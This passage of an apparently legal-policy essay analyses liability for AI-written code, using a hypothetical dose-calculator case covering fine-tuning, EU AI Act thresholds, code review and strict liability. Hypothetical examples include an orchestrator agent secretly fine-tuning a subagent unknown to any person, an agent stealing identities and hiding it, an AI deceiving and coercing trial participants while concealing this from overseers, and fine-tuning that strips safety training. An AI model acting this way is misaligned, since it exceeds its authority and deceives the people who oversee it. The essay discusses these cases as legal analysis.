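| Removing the safeguards | 500,000 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | About 1/33,000,000 |

Even if the runs counted together, B could repeat its fine-tuning every night for more than 200 years before reaching the threshold. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, says the guidelines do not specify whether successive changes add up, and the firm advises modifiers to keep track of them.

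Freshfields explains that if B does not know how much compute A used and cannot estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models. B would still be far below either threshold.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that modifiers should become providers only in exceptional circumstances. This is reasonable if the aim is to spare thousands of small companies from paperwork, but the amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of danger. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites experiments in which fine-tuning cheaply removed a model's safety training, and others in which it weakened safety unintentionally. Conversely, a company that trained a model on trillions of tokens of Finnish text might cross the compute threshold without making the model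 any more dangerous.

The Commission calls the one-third threshold an indicative criterion, so it is not a fixed boundary. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission will assess changes case by case. A regulator could therefore treat a small but dangerous modification as significant, and the modifier would have little warning.

The test also does not determine who pays for an injury. If B crosses the threshold, it has to meet the Act's obligations for its modification, but it does not automatically owe the patient compensation. B can still be a manufacturer under the liability directive if it stays below the threshold. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* gives the example of a company that fine-tunes a model modestly and sells a system built on it under its own brand. That company is the provider of the system but not of the model, and the liability directive treats system providers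 as manufacturers.

The directive lets product safety rules define a substantial modification, so B might still argue that the guidelines are such a rule and that their threshold applies. The argument is weak because the guidelines are not binding and concern who must document a model, not whether a change made it unsafe. If a court accepted the argument, though, almost no fine-tuning would count as substantial.

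According to Orrick, the original provider apparently remains responsible for compliance below the threshold, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. The Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider what they changed, so Orrick suggests that providers use contracts to require reports of modifications, allow audits and restrict some kinds of fine-tuning. Such a contract could also affect liability. If it gave A the right to approve B's changes and A approved them, A would find it harder to argue that they were outside its control.

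### Two proposals for modified models

Zhang (2026) argues in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as an ordinary way of using a model. Zhang calls it "capability reconfiguration" because it changes what a model will do, how risky it is and which jobs it suits. Under Zhang's proposal, liability would depend on who could control the change. Modifiers would owe a duty of care throughout fine-tuning and would have to disclose risks and keep records. An objective test would determine which new capabilities they should have foreseen, and separate rules would cover liability for training data.

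This would suit the hospital patient's claim against B quite well. If B trained the model for medical coding, it should have checked how the model delegates medical work, and its records would show whether it did. Control is harder to assign when A runs the training on its own servers and B supplies only the examples, because each controls part of the training.

Zhang thinks the AI Act has begun to move towards this position through its rules on substantial modification. It has not moved far for general-purpose models, though, because the one-third test excludes nearly all fine-tuning.

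Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford are more cautious about putting duties on modifiers. They define a downstream developer broadly as anyone who modifies another company's model, including by building tools around it, so both B and C would count. Many such developers exist, including individuals, and they may not know enough about the original model to find the risks they create. But the original developer cannot predict every modification.

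They compare regulating modifiers directly, requiring original developers to limit the risks of modification, and relying on voluntary guidance or clearer tort law. They recommend that governments start with guidance for everyone, include modification risks in any rules for original developers, and add targeted duties for modifiers if modifiers can still raise risks to an unacceptable level.

The two proposals are compatible, because Zhang is mainly concerned with who pays after an injury, while Williams and colleagues are mainly concerned with preventing one. They worry most about modifications that help people build weapons or attack computers. Limits on such modifications would do little to prevent a mistake like B's, which could come from legitimate training. For injuries caused by such mistakes, holding the modifier liable seems more useful than further restricting what it may train.

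### When an agent does the fine-tuning

An agent with access to a training service can also modify a model. Suppose C's orchestrator finds E's model too expensive, so it downloads a free model, fine-tunes it overnight on D's old code and uses the result as a subagent. No person at C or D knows this happened.

The directive's rule on modifiers applies to a "natural or legal person", so the orchestrator cannot be the modifier. But a person also counts as a manufacturer if they have a product made for them or make one for their own use. If D told the agent to build itself a cheaper subagent, D fits these descriptions well, and D put the new model into service by using it in its business.

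If D asked only for an updated calculator, C is the better candidate. C designed an agent that decides when to retrain models, so the retraining is part of how C's product works. The rule on systems that keep learning after sale supports this, since it prevents a manufacturer from attributing such changes to someone else. D would remain liable for the calculator it released.

American courts would face a similar question. In *Robinson*, the customer altered the machine, but if A's model, acting as the orchestrator, had weakened the safeguards in a copy of itself, A could not easily call this an outsider's alteration. In California, AB 316 would also prevent A, C and D from raising the defense that the agent retrained the model autonomously.

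### The dose-calculator case with two different origins

We return to the original facts, in which B did the fine-tuning. Here we assume that the orchestrator left out the fact that patients' safety depended on the code, and that E's model would have used the right units if given this information. An expert gives the same 10,000 test jobs to A's original model and B's descendant.

In one version, A's original model and B's fine-tuned model each omit the safety requirement 400 times. The flaw came from A, and B's training made no difference. In another version, A's model omits it 10 times and B's omits it 400 times. Here the flaw came from B, which had trained the model on thousands of short medical answers, and the model learned to write short instructions as well.

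The table assumes that courts treat the models as products and accept that a defect in the orchestrator caused the injury through the calculator.

| Rule | The flaw came from A | The flaw came from B |
|---|---|---|
| New York product law | A is liable, because the alteration did not cause the injury. B is also liable, as a seller. | B is liable. A probably is not liable for its design, but may be for failing to warn B. |
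| States where a foreseeable alteration is no automatic defence | A and B are liable. | B is liable. A may be too, if a safer design would have withstood ordinary fine-tuning. |
| EU directive, B downloaded the weights | A is liable. B is too if it sells the model under its own name. | B is liable. A escapes if it proves that the flaw was probably absent from its model and that the change was outside its control. |
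| EU directive, B used A's fine-tuning service | A is liable. B is too if it sells the model under its own name. | Both are probably liable, because A authorised the change. |
| AI Act's one-third test | B is not a provider of the model, which does not affect who pays. | The same. |

The test results could also fall in between. Suppose A's model omits the requirement 200 times and B's omits it 400 times, because B's training kept all the old omissions and added 200 new ones. If nothing else distinguishes the omission that injured the patient, there is a 50% chance that A's model would have made it anyway. Because American law requires more than 50%, the patient could lose negligence claims against both A and B, even though both were careless. A strict product liability claim against B avoids the problem, since B sold the model with both the old and the new omissions.

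In the EU, the patient could also ask the court to presume that A's part of the flaw caused the injury. That presumption requires a likely causal link, but the directive does not specify whether a 50% chance is enough.

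## AI-written code and the case for limiting the developer's liability

Testing A's and B's models side by side may show where the orchestrator's flaw began, but A can argue more simply that, whatever the orchestrator did, D could have read the resulting code before releasing it. On this view, a developer's responsibility should end once the work reaches someone who understands the risks and decides to go ahead.

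### Why responsibility might stop at D

People use the same coding model to write games, tax software and dose calculators. A cannot know which mistakes matter in each of them, but D knows which ones matter in its own product and can always decide not to release an update. D can also pay A or C to share the risk. The price would reflect the danger, so a games studio would pay little and a medical company much more.

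In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that for most of American history, contracts settled who paid when a product failed. In the mid-twentieth century a group of judges and scholars decided that ordinary buyers could not bargain with large corporations, and that strict liability would make manufacturers compete on safety. In *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), the California Supreme Court held a car dealer strictly liable even though its contract with the buyer limited what it owed.

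Ball considers the results a failure. Medical malpractice premiums rose by 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, vaccine makers left the American market, and towns removed diving boards from their swimming pools. He also complains that injured people sue the richest company with any plausible connection to the harm. In the dose-calculator case, that company is probably A.

This history shows that liability can drive useful things off the market, but not that it did more harm than good. Ball concedes that nobody can say how many lives strict liability saved. He also corrected the essay, because design defect claims, the usual kind brought against AI models, are now closer to negligence than he had written.

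In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball notes that companies sell software "as is" under contracts that disclaim all liability. He would keep this protection for traditional software but doubts that it can or should last for AI. One compromise he considers would protect any developer that follows the industry's best practices. His more ambitious idea is for AI systems to negotiate a separate contract for each commercial use, with generous terms for a florist and stricter ones for a hospital. Participating developers would be immune from tort claims. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and the contracts could provide for injured bystanders. Ball accepts that such contracts would not be enough for a catastrophe such as an accidental pandemic.

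A reader commenting on Hyperdimensional identified the main weakness of Ball's proposal. Contracts can divide a loss between the companies that agree to them, but the dispute is over what a careless developer owes a stranger who agreed to nothing. The hospital patient had no part in the contracts between A, B, C and D, so could not have asked for better terms, and each company would save money by leaving patients out. Ball's contracts would therefore protect patients only if the law required it, and the law would then have to decide how much a patient should get, which tort law already tries to do.

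### Relying on a buyer who knows the danger

Several existing rules let a supplier rely on what its customer knows. Under the sophisticated-user rule, a manufacturer does not have to warn trained people about dangers already known in their trade. A California court applied this rule to a certified air-conditioning technician who sued over a common refrigerant. The learned-intermediary rule lets a drug company warn the prescribing doctor rather than every patient.

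In *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), the Supreme Court of California extended this reasoning to industrial suppliers. William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, handled asbestos cement pipe in the 1970s and later developed a fatal cancer. Johns-Manville made the pipe, and Special Electric had brokered asbestos sales to Johns-Manville. The court held that a supplier can satisfy its duty to warn end users by warning the buyer, or by selling to a sufficiently sophisticated buyer, provided the supplier reasonably relies on the buyer to warn those users. A jury usually decides whether that reliance was reasonable, based on how dangerous the material is, how likely the buyer is to warn others, and whether the supplier could have warned them itself.

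Special Electric lost even though Johns-Manville knew as much about asbestos as any company in the country. According to HarrisMartin's *Calif. Supreme Court Adopts Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine*, Special Electric had not shown that it "actually and reasonably" relied on Johns-Manville to warn people like Webb. The jury had assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18% to Special Electric and the rest to others.

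In the dose-calculator case, A would probably defeat a claim that it should have warned patients about coding errors in general, because A has no way to reach them and any medical software company knows that AI systems write faulty code. But this defence applies only to claims about missing warnings, so it does not excuse careless training or a defective model. It also requires the buyer to know about the danger that caused the injury. D may know that AI makes coding errors but not that C's agent drops safety requirements when it delegates.

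The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, a bill that U.S. Senator Lummis introduced in June 2025, would go further by making developers immune from liability when a licensed professional uses their AI to serve a client and the AI makes an error. The immunity would not cover recklessness, and a developer would qualify only if it published how it tested the model, what instructions it gave the model and how the model is known to fail. It would have to update these documents within 30 days of discovering a serious new kind of failure, or lose its immunity for harm that the delay caused.

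The bill would probably not help A. The doctors and pharmacists who use D's calculator are licensed professionals, but the calculator is ordinary software written by an AI system. D's programmers used the AI, and American states rarely license programmers. The bill's reasoning depends on a professional who owes a duty to the client and exercises independent judgment, and AI-written code often reaches the public without passing through such a professional.

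### From the first draft to a stranger's product

The faulty code in D's update might be a function of a few lines that converts a prescribed dose into the amount a nurse should give. By the time E's model has written the function and C's agent has accepted it, E and C may each have been careless, but nobody has a claim until the function hurts someone.

An engineer at D then receives the code as a pull request, and D becomes responsible for finding what a competent reviewer would find. This doesn't normally release C or E. Under section 452 of the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a person's failure to prevent harm is not a superseding cause just because they had the chance to prevent it, unless the whole duty has passed to them. To decide whether it has, courts look at how serious the danger was, what the later person knew about it and how much time had gone by.

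Whether the duty has passed to D therefore depends heavily on what the engineer knew. It probably has if the engineer noticed that the function confused milligrams with micrograms and approved it anyway, because that was an informed decision. An engineer who missed the error or never opened the file made no decision about that danger.

Once D merges the function and releases the update, the function is part of D's product and D is responsible for it as the manufacturer. Some companies let software approve and merge an agent's code. If D does this, no human has considered the function, so there is no informed individual to hold responsible. The hospital's decision to install the update does not change this, because hospital staff rarely see the code they install.

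Suppose D also publishes the function in a free library under a licence that disclaims all liability, and F, an infusion pump maker, later copies the function. F may not know that AI wrote it, but F is responsible for the safety of its pump, including the copied code. The licence may prevent F from suing D, but it does not bind a patient whom the pump injures. That patient would still have to persuade a court that D owed a duty of care when it gave the code away. In the EU, the exclusion for non-commercial open-source software might also protect D.

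Whether E should be liable depends on the error. If the function confused units from the start, the pump fails for the same reason as the calculator, despite the copying and the eight months. If the function was correct for adults and F used it for newborn babies, F created the danger and E should not have to pay.

### How much review takes place

All this assumes that somebody reads the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer ordered a doubling of output with AI in June 2025. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The study compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracts the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Its main estimate is that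 AI raised a developer's output by about half at the usage levels of April 2026, although the company's raw figure, pull requests per active developer, doubled.

Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which roughly tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from 19% to 84%. If the baselines are comparable, about nine times as many pull requests as before went through with no human review. The number that received written comments from a human also rose, by roughly two thirds, so the company's reviewers were doing more work than before.

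The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses defects and incidents. A company reverses a change when somebody notices a problem, and a calculator that gives a plausible but wrong dose may run for months before anyone notices. The review figures are also company-wide trends with no comparison group. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were no less likely than others to get a human review. The decline in review seems to come from the volume of code, and it affected all code.

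*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar pattern in the public code of 224 organisations with AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the review rate was already only about half in early 2024, before such agents were common, and later fell below 30%. Review comments per line of code have roughly halved since early 2024.

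Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, give some reason to think that people still limit how much code gets released. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still need people, such as reviewing code and launching products.

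However, the same numbers would appear whether reviewers were rejecting dangerous code or good code was waiting in a queue, so the slow stage does not necessarily show careful review. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. Their data also leave out most software that businesses buy or build for internal use, which would include much hospital software. Neither study measured whether AI-written code injures more people than code written by humans.

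### What A can expect of a reviewer

These findings weaken the argument that D's review should end A's responsibility. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the volume of AI-written code can tire reviewers and lead to shallow or skipped reviews. It also describes a rule that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." A company that sells coding models can therefore foresee that a customer may approve code without reading it. Hurried review cannot be a superseding cause if it is one of the reasons a developer should take care.

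Developers also have evidence that some of their customers are not experts. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, partly to learn whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex work. A developer that studies this question would struggle to argue that it expected a trained programmer to check every line.

A can fairly reply that foreseeing a bad review does not make it responsible for staffing D's review team, so the patient still has to identify something A should have done differently. C could take more obvious precautions. Its agent could mark every change that affects a unit of measurement and refuse to merge it until a named person has confirmed it. A could train its model to state which requirements it passed on and what it left untested, but only C can make D's engineer check a change before it is merged.

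A's position is better if D has a rule like StrongDM's. Unlike an engineer with sixty pull requests waiting, a company that knows the risks and forbids human review has made a deliberate choice. But a company can decide to trust agents in general without accepting this particular error, and it might have spent the money on better automated tests instead of human review.

### Does cheaper proof raise the standard for D?

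D could also use AI to check the code. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its written specification for every input the proof covers, whereas testing tries only some of those inputs. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), such proofs used to take years of expert effort, but Claude has now proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

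A falling price can turn an optional precaution into a required one. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose a proof would cut the chance of a $1,000,000 injury from 3% to 1%, reducing the expected harm by $20,000. D can reasonably skip the proof if it costs $300,000, but needs another reason to skip it if AI lowers the cost to $15,000.

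The proofs produced so far would not have saved the patient. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A calculator can recommend a thousand times the right dose without crashing. D would need a proof about the dose itself, which requires a specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. Their employer sells formal verification, but their point is sound. If the agent that confused the units also wrote the specification, the proof could certify the wrong dose.

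A dose calculator is unusually well suited to such a proof, because it is mostly arithmetic and a pharmacist can state the right answers. It is probably too early for a court to find D careless for lacking one. A court could more easily fault D for omitting a check that rejects any dose above a safe maximum. That check would have caught this error and taken almost no effort to add. Both precautions depend on knowledge that D has and E lacks, which is the best argument for putting most of the responsibility on D.

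### The dose-calculator case, with and without an injury

If D's engineer saw the unit error and released the update anyway, the case for stopping liability at D succeeds. D owes the patient $1,000,000, and A, B, C and E probably owe nothing. If D cannot pay in full, the patient goes without the rest, which is a drawback of the rule even where it is fair to the other companies.

Suppose the engineer approved the code after two minutes without comment. D is still liable, because a careful maker of medical software would have tested the doses. But the engineer did not know that the orchestrator had dropped the safety requirement or that the units were wrong, so the approval should not protect anyone else. The patient can still sue A, C or E, and must prove carelessness or a defect as before. D's poor review would reduce their shares. If a jury assigned A 18% of the fault, the same share Special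 Electric received in *Webb*, A would owe $180,000 in a state where each company pays only its own share.

The result changes if the loss is purely financial. Suppose a nurse notices the first wrong dose before anyone is hurt, but the hospital has to switch off the calculator and postpone operations, losing $1,000,000 in income. The hospital's contract with D excludes lost income and limits any claim to the annual fee of $50,000.

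Under the economic loss rule, a person who has lost only money generally cannot recover it through negligence or product liability. If two companies have a contract, the rule holds them to its terms. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike led Delta Air Lines to cancel 7,000 flights. When Delta sued, a judge rejected its arguments against applying the rule because two sophisticated companies could have agreed to avoid it, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that Delta may still try to prove gross negligence, or extreme carelessness. Even if Delta succeeds, the contract may limit the damages to single-digit millions of dollars, as CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against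 CrowdStrike* notes.

The hospital would therefore recover at most $50,000 from D unless it could prove gross negligence, which might include releasing medical software that no person had read or tested. The hospital has no contract with A, B, C or E and probably has no claim against them. California's highest court took this approach in 2019, when it refused to let businesses recover for customers they lost because of a nearby gas leak. The court reasoned that financial losses spread from one business to the next, and it saw no sensible place to cut off liability.

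Ball's preference for contracts is much more convincing here than in the patient's case. The hospital chose D's product, could have negotiated a higher limit and can insure against lost income. The wider duty of care that Ramakrishnan proposes would not help the hospital, because confusing two units does not resemble fraud or any other serious wrongdoing.

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue favours a stricter rule for AI that handles money and would apply strict liability when such a system fails to carry out a transaction properly. Under this rule, if E's model had put the same kind of unit error into a trading program, and the program had bought a thousand times as many shares as the customer ordered, the customer could recover the loss without proving that anyone was careless.

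## Strict liability for the original developer, and its effect on care

Logue's rule would cover AI that handles money. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues for broader strict liability that would apply to the companies that train and deploy the most advanced AI systems. An injured person would have to prove that the system caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless or that the system was defective.

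Strict liability would avoid the 20% problem, in which A can skip $500,000 of testing and owe nothing because no patient can prove that the tests would have prevented their injury. A would instead owe all ten patients, so tests that prevented two of the injuries would save it $1.5 million after the cost of testing.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts often accept weaker proof of causation once a plaintiff has shown clear carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a court may infer that the carelessness caused it. The inference would be hard to draw for A's patients, since the evidence indicates a 20% chance that carelessness caused the harm.

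### Weil's case

AI companies profit from their systems while third parties bear part of the risk. Economists call such a cost a negative externality, and a common remedy is to tax it. A tax suits greenhouse gases because scientists can estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Nobody can say how much danger a particular design decision adds to an AI model, but people can often trace an injury to a specific system and company. Weil therefore prefers to make developers pay for injuries after they happen.

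In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil also argues that courts in negligence cases seldom consider whether someone should have done a thing at all. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects courts to consider only whether AI companies followed established safety practices.

Ramakrishnan thinks this understates what negligence law can do. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could take the same view of an AI model. But few models will be that clearly unfit for release, and in closer cases a jury will probably want to hear about a specific precaution the developer failed to take.

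Strict liability also gives developers more reason to research new safety methods. Under negligence law, a developer that already uses the industry's established methods has little to gain from inventing a better one, whereas a strictly liable developer gains whenever a new method prevents an injury.

Weil helped to design a narrower version, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. In his example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides this from the user. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and if neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The bill would probably not help the hospital patient, because C and D could both foresee that an agent might write faulty code.

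### Tigers, explosives and AI models

Under strict liability, the law already makes some people pay for harm even if they were careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* mentions blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The keeper of a wild animal must pay for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was. Under the traditional rule for dogs, by contrast, an owner is strictly liable only after learning that the particular dog is unusually dangerous.

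Developers cannot fully predict or control their AI models, just as keepers cannot fully predict or control tigers. But the law holds a tiger's keeper strictly liable for the harm it does, not the dealer who sold it. A is most like a keeper when it runs the model on its own computers and can switch it off, whereas B is the keeper if it downloads the model and runs its own copy.

A court would more likely apply the test for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* sets two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The older *Restatement (Second)* instead lists six factors for a court to weigh:

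- how likely the activity is to cause harm;
- how serious the harm is likely to be;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- how common the activity is;
- whether it suits the place where it happens;
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

*I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) applies the six factors to a widely used program that selected patients for extra medical care and favoured White patients over Black ones. Henson concludes that using the program may be abnormally dangerous. The article compares AI with early nuclear power because the creators of both acknowledged that they did not fully understand what harm their technology could do. Henson would drop the factors about place and common usage for AI.

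The place factor makes little sense for software. Dropping the common-usage factor is riskier. Courts do not apply strict liability to driving, which kills people even when drivers are careful, in large part because driving is so common. Without that factor, many ordinary technologies might be subject to strict liability.

Weil argues that training the most advanced models is not in common usage, because it takes enormous computing power, and that the real dispute will be over the size of the risk. Ramakrishnan expects many more companies to become able to build dangerous models, which would weaken Weil's point about common usage. He adds that courts usually apply this doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to sellers. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose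 strict liability on its makers under current law.

The hospital patient's claim would fail the *Restatement (Third)* test in any case. The test assumes that everyone, including D, takes reasonable care, and a medical software company that tested its doses carefully would have caught the unit error. A legislature would probably have to change the law before the patient could recover from A without proving carelessness or a defect.

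### Damages for disasters that did not happen

A company cannot be made to pay in full for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or leaves no working courts. Weil proposes making developers pay for such risks earlier, through punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish or deter. A developer would owe them when its system caused a smaller injury in a way that suggested the system could have caused a disaster.

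In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer a $100,000 loss. A jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Divided among the participants, it would give each of them $20 million on top of the $100,000.

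*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is one plaintiff's punitive damages, and N is the expected cost of the harm that nobody could compensate. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total for everyone the system is expected to injure in ways a company could pay for. EP measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of that measure across injuries. The measure is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. In the clinical trial, each participant accounts for one hundredth of the total compensation and EP equals EA, so each participant's punitive damages are $2 billion × 1/100 × 1, or $20 million.

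The E terms matter for ordinary accidents. Checking for mixed-up units prevents wrong doses but not catastrophes, so the hospital patient would get no punitive damages.

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his proposal, acknowledges that punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness and that no court has based them on harm that never happened. A legislature could remove both obstacles, but it could not so easily change the constitutional limit on punitive damages. The US Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be valid, and the award in the clinical trial is 200 times the compensation.

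The amount would also depend on the probability of catastrophe, which experts can barely estimate. If it were 0.02% instead of 0.2%, each participant would get $2 million instead of $20 million. Weil answers that every safety policy rests on an estimate of the risk, and that a jury would know more than a regulator because it would have seen the system fail. That is fair, but a regulator does not have to turn its estimate into an award for one plaintiff. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests diverting part of the money into an AI safety fund, which would at least reduce the windfall.

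Weil also accepts that the scheme works badly if disasters are likely to come without smaller accidents first.

### Benefits that nobody pays the developer for

Ramakrishnan's central objection is the earlier one about benefits that the developer isn't paid for. It applies to single answers as well as to whole models. He discusses a model that answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Suppose its answers prevent illness worth $5 million but also help one person cause a $1 million injury, and the developer earns $100,000 from the conversations. A strictly liable developer would train the model to refuse such questions. A developer liable only for carelessness could let it answer if that was reasonable.

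Weil replies that governments should reward such benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of excusing developers from paying for harm. Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not change how the model behaves. Even with $10 million a year from the government, the developer would be $900,000 better off if the model refused. The subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, and it is hard to imagine an agency that could run such a scheme.

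Weil's better reply is that developers can often reduce a risk without giving up the benefit. For example, the model could keep answering questions about doses but respond differently to someone who seems distressed. The objection is also weaker for a coding agent sold to businesses, because the seller can charge more for dangerous uses.

### Reasons not to look for risks

Testing a model for dangerous behaviour creates evidence that a plaintiff may use to prove that the model caused an injury, or to show that the developer knew of the danger and should pay punitive damages. Ramakrishnan worries that developers will therefore test and disclose less. They have this incentive under negligence law too, but there a record of thorough testing also helps them prove reasonable care, which is not a defence to strict liability.

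A strictly liable developer, however, pays whether or not it knew about a flaw, so it gains by finding the flaw before anyone is hurt. That is why A would pay for tests in the example of the ten patients. The worry is more serious when a victim would need the developer's own records to connect the injury to the model.

Punitive damages on Weil's formula would make the problem worse, because he expects the estimate of N to come from tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer whose own test found a 0.2% chance of catastrophe would be giving the jury a figure to use against it. The formula counts what the developer should have known as well as what it did know, so ignorance is not supposed to be an excuse. But if nobody ran a test, a plaintiff would struggle to prove what it would have found.

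*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes the opposite approach, in which companies receive immunity from liability in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. Senator Lummis's bill offers a similar bargain. Immunity makes it safer for a company to reveal a risk, but the company then has less financial reason to remove it.

### Which company takes the precaution

When several companies could prevent an injury, the liability rule also affects which of them acts. Suppose a job has a 10% chance of causing a $1,000,000 injury. The developer could make a fix, the deployer could run a check, or both could act.

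| Precaution | Cost | Remaining chance of injury | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer's fix | $20,000 | 4% | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Deployer's check | $30,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| Both | $50,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $70,000 |

The fix alone gives the lowest total because, once the developer has made it, the check would cost $30,000 and prevent only $20,000 of expected harm.

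If only the developer is strictly liable, it spends $20,000 on the fix to save $60,000 in expected payments. The deployer does nothing, and the total cost is $60,000. If only the deployer is strictly liable, the developer has no reason to make the fix. The deployer spends $30,000 on the check to save $50,000 in expected payments, and the total cost is $80,000.

A contract can correct this. If the developer makes the fix, the deployer would skip the check and expect to pay $40,000 for injuries, instead of $80,000 for the check and injuries together. The deployer would therefore pay up to $40,000 for the fix, and the developer would accept anything above $20,000. At a price of $30,000, each would be $10,000 better off.

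For this to happen, the deployer has to know that the fix exists, be able to confirm that the developer made it, and expect to pay if someone is injured. In the dose-calculator case, D has a contract with C but not with A, so any payment from D to A might have to pass through C and B. Williams and colleagues note that a contract between an original developer and a modifier can affect which of them bears the risk of liability. Such contracts can undo a good rule, because if A makes every customer promise to reimburse it, A is in the same position as a developer that is not liable.

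The example favours developer liability only because the fix is cheap. If the fix cost $50,000, the check alone would be best, with a total cost of $80,000. But a solely liable developer would still make the fix, bringing the total to $90,000, unless it could pay the deployer to check instead.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economist Steven Shavell's principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. It adds that when several parties can each reduce the harm, a party with no liability will tend to do too little. In the original example, the deployer's inaction does no damage. But if the check cost only $10,000, taking both precautions would be best, at $50,000, and holding only the developer or only the deployer liable would not produce both. Negligence law could, if courts treated each omission as careless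 and the injured person could prove what harm each one caused.

Making the deployer liable can also change what the developer builds, because deployers then want different products. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models a company that designs an AI tool and a doctor who chooses whether to rely on it. The tool works less well for disadvantaged patients, and the doctor is liable if relying on it leads to the wrong treatment. The doctor can use the tool too much when liability is low, too little when it is moderate, and too much again when it is high, depending on how strongly liability affects the company's design. Moderate liability could therefore leave disadvantaged patients without a useful tool, even though the liability is meant to protect them.

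### When a weak rule reduces safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes minimum safety standards, not liability, in a chain of two companies. The first company builds a general model and the second adapts it. They agree how to share the revenue before the first company chooses how safe to make the model. The second company can then make it safer but not less safe. Each company pays for its own improvements, and larger improvements cost more, but a safer product earns more. If either company drops out, both earn nothing. A fuller version of the analysis includes performance as well as safety.

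A numerical example shows what can go wrong. Suppose revenue equals the final safety level, the companies split the revenue equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, the upstream company raises safety to 0.25, the downstream company then raises it to 0.5, and each makes a profit of about 0.19.

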